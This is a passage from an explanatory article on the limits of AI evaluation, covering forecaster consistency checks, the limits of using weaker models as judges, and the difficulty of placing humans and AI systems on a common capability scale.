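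Later work by Paleka and colleagues measured how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. In the bankruptcy example, the trader could sell both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency can therefore be an early sign of quality in ordinary forecasters, but the correlation might not hold for systems trained to pass the checks.

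### Using a model to judge a stronger one

The cheapest way to score open-ended work is to have another AI model judge it. A judge weaker than the systems it scores can reverse their ranking, as a flawed answer key can. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer right whenever it matches its own, even if both are wrong. A scores 90 because it shares 10 of the judge's errors, while B shares only 5 and scores 85, although it is right on 95.

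Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this can happen for any set of systems that are right wherever the judge is right. Even a judge whose verdicts are right 95 per cent of the time can score one system 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, which is enough to reverse a true gap of almost 10 points.

Testers can correct a judge's bias with a smaller set of trusted verdicts. Suppose a model judges 10,000 answers and experts also judge 500 of them. If the model's average on those 500 is 4 points higher than the experts', testers subtract 4 points from its average on the rest. The corrected score is right on average, but the 500 expert verdicts still leave some uncertainty.

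Dorner and colleagues showed that the judge can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system it is evaluating, ρ² cannot exceed ½. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed, however many answers it marks.

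In experiments with a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot test, the possible saving was usually less than a factor of two, and often much less. With yes-or-no verdicts, it was below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the proof does not depend on which models testers use. The proof also applies to human judges who are less accurate than the system.

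The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises to a factor of 20. So Marro and colleagues' narrow questions could help, because a weak model may judge a single alleged error well. Extra information about the judge could also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds bounds on the judge's error rates into the estimate. But those bounds have to hold for the new system, and testers may know them only from older ones.

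Several judges can also agree without being right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three models rate legal arguments about European human rights cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.41 on how comprehensive the arguments were, and the people at 0.09. Yet each model's ratings correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the models followed a pattern of their own. But the people agreed so little that even an excellent judge might not have matched their consensus closely.

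### People and models on one scale

Statistical models like the one for questions and answers can also put people and AI systems on a common scale. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to a scale closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treated each group as another AI model with scores on some of the benchmarks.

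| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The lab extended the trend of the best models in a straight line and estimated that AI would reach the top performers in October 2027, with a range from May 2027 to March 2028. The range does not include uncertainty about where the top performers belong. Their position is based on two listed scores of 90 per cent, one from a three-time gold medallist on a set of mathematics problems and the other from a top player on GeoBench, a test of geography. The data also stop at GPT-5, so they do not show where the best models of late 2026 stand.

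The order of the groups depends on which tests the scale includes. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, such as common-sense puzzles that people find easy but AI systems used to find hard. When those were included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. This happened because most average people had taken the tests that are easy for people, most experts had taken the hard ones, and the statistical model counted tests that were hard for AI as hard for everyone. The lab therefore limits its results to technical and scientific benchmarks and suggests separate scales for different kinds of ability.

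*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's level by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If this share is p, the level is −log_B(p). With B = 10, one person in ten could answer a level 1 question, and one in a thousand could answer a level 3 question.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world, so language models estimated p from the results of smaller groups. Romero and colleagues checked this method by having models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's results unchanged. On an international school test, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' adjustments apparently made the estimates worse there, since their predictions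 correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83.

The world's population also limits the scale. With about eight billion people and B = 10, a question that only one person can answer is at level 9.9. Nobody could answer a question at a higher level, so no human result could confirm that the scale still worked there. Even at levels well below 9.9, the estimates depend on people so rare that they are unlikely to appear in any test sample.

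### The missing distance from the optimum

None of these methods measures how far a system is from the best possible result. In the question-and-answer model, adding 3 to every system's strength and every question's difficulty leaves all the predicted results unchanged. Marro and colleagues therefore set the average strength to zero by convention, and no point on the scale represents a perfect answer.

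Second Thoughts asks whether Stockfish would crush the chess champion Magnus Carlsen because computers are extremely good at chess or because people are bad at it. Testers cannot tell from games between the two, although in solved games they can compare a program with perfect play. FrontierCS 2 also ranks agents on a statistical scale, but its tasks have measurements such as running time, so testers can see what a higher rank means in practice. They have no such measurement for interpreting a rating of strategic advice.

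The distance between two systems is hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units in the way that the Celsius scale does. The step from 2 to 3 on the common scale may therefore be a much larger or smaller improvement than the step from 3 to 4. An Elo lead corresponds to a definite win rate, but a 75 per cent win rate could come from slightly better advice on most questions or from much better advice on three-quarters of them.

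If a new system clearly beats the old leader in a sound contest, the old leader was not at the optimum. If new systems stop winning, they may be stuck or at the optimum, as with any flat score, or they may have improved in ways the judges cannot recognise.
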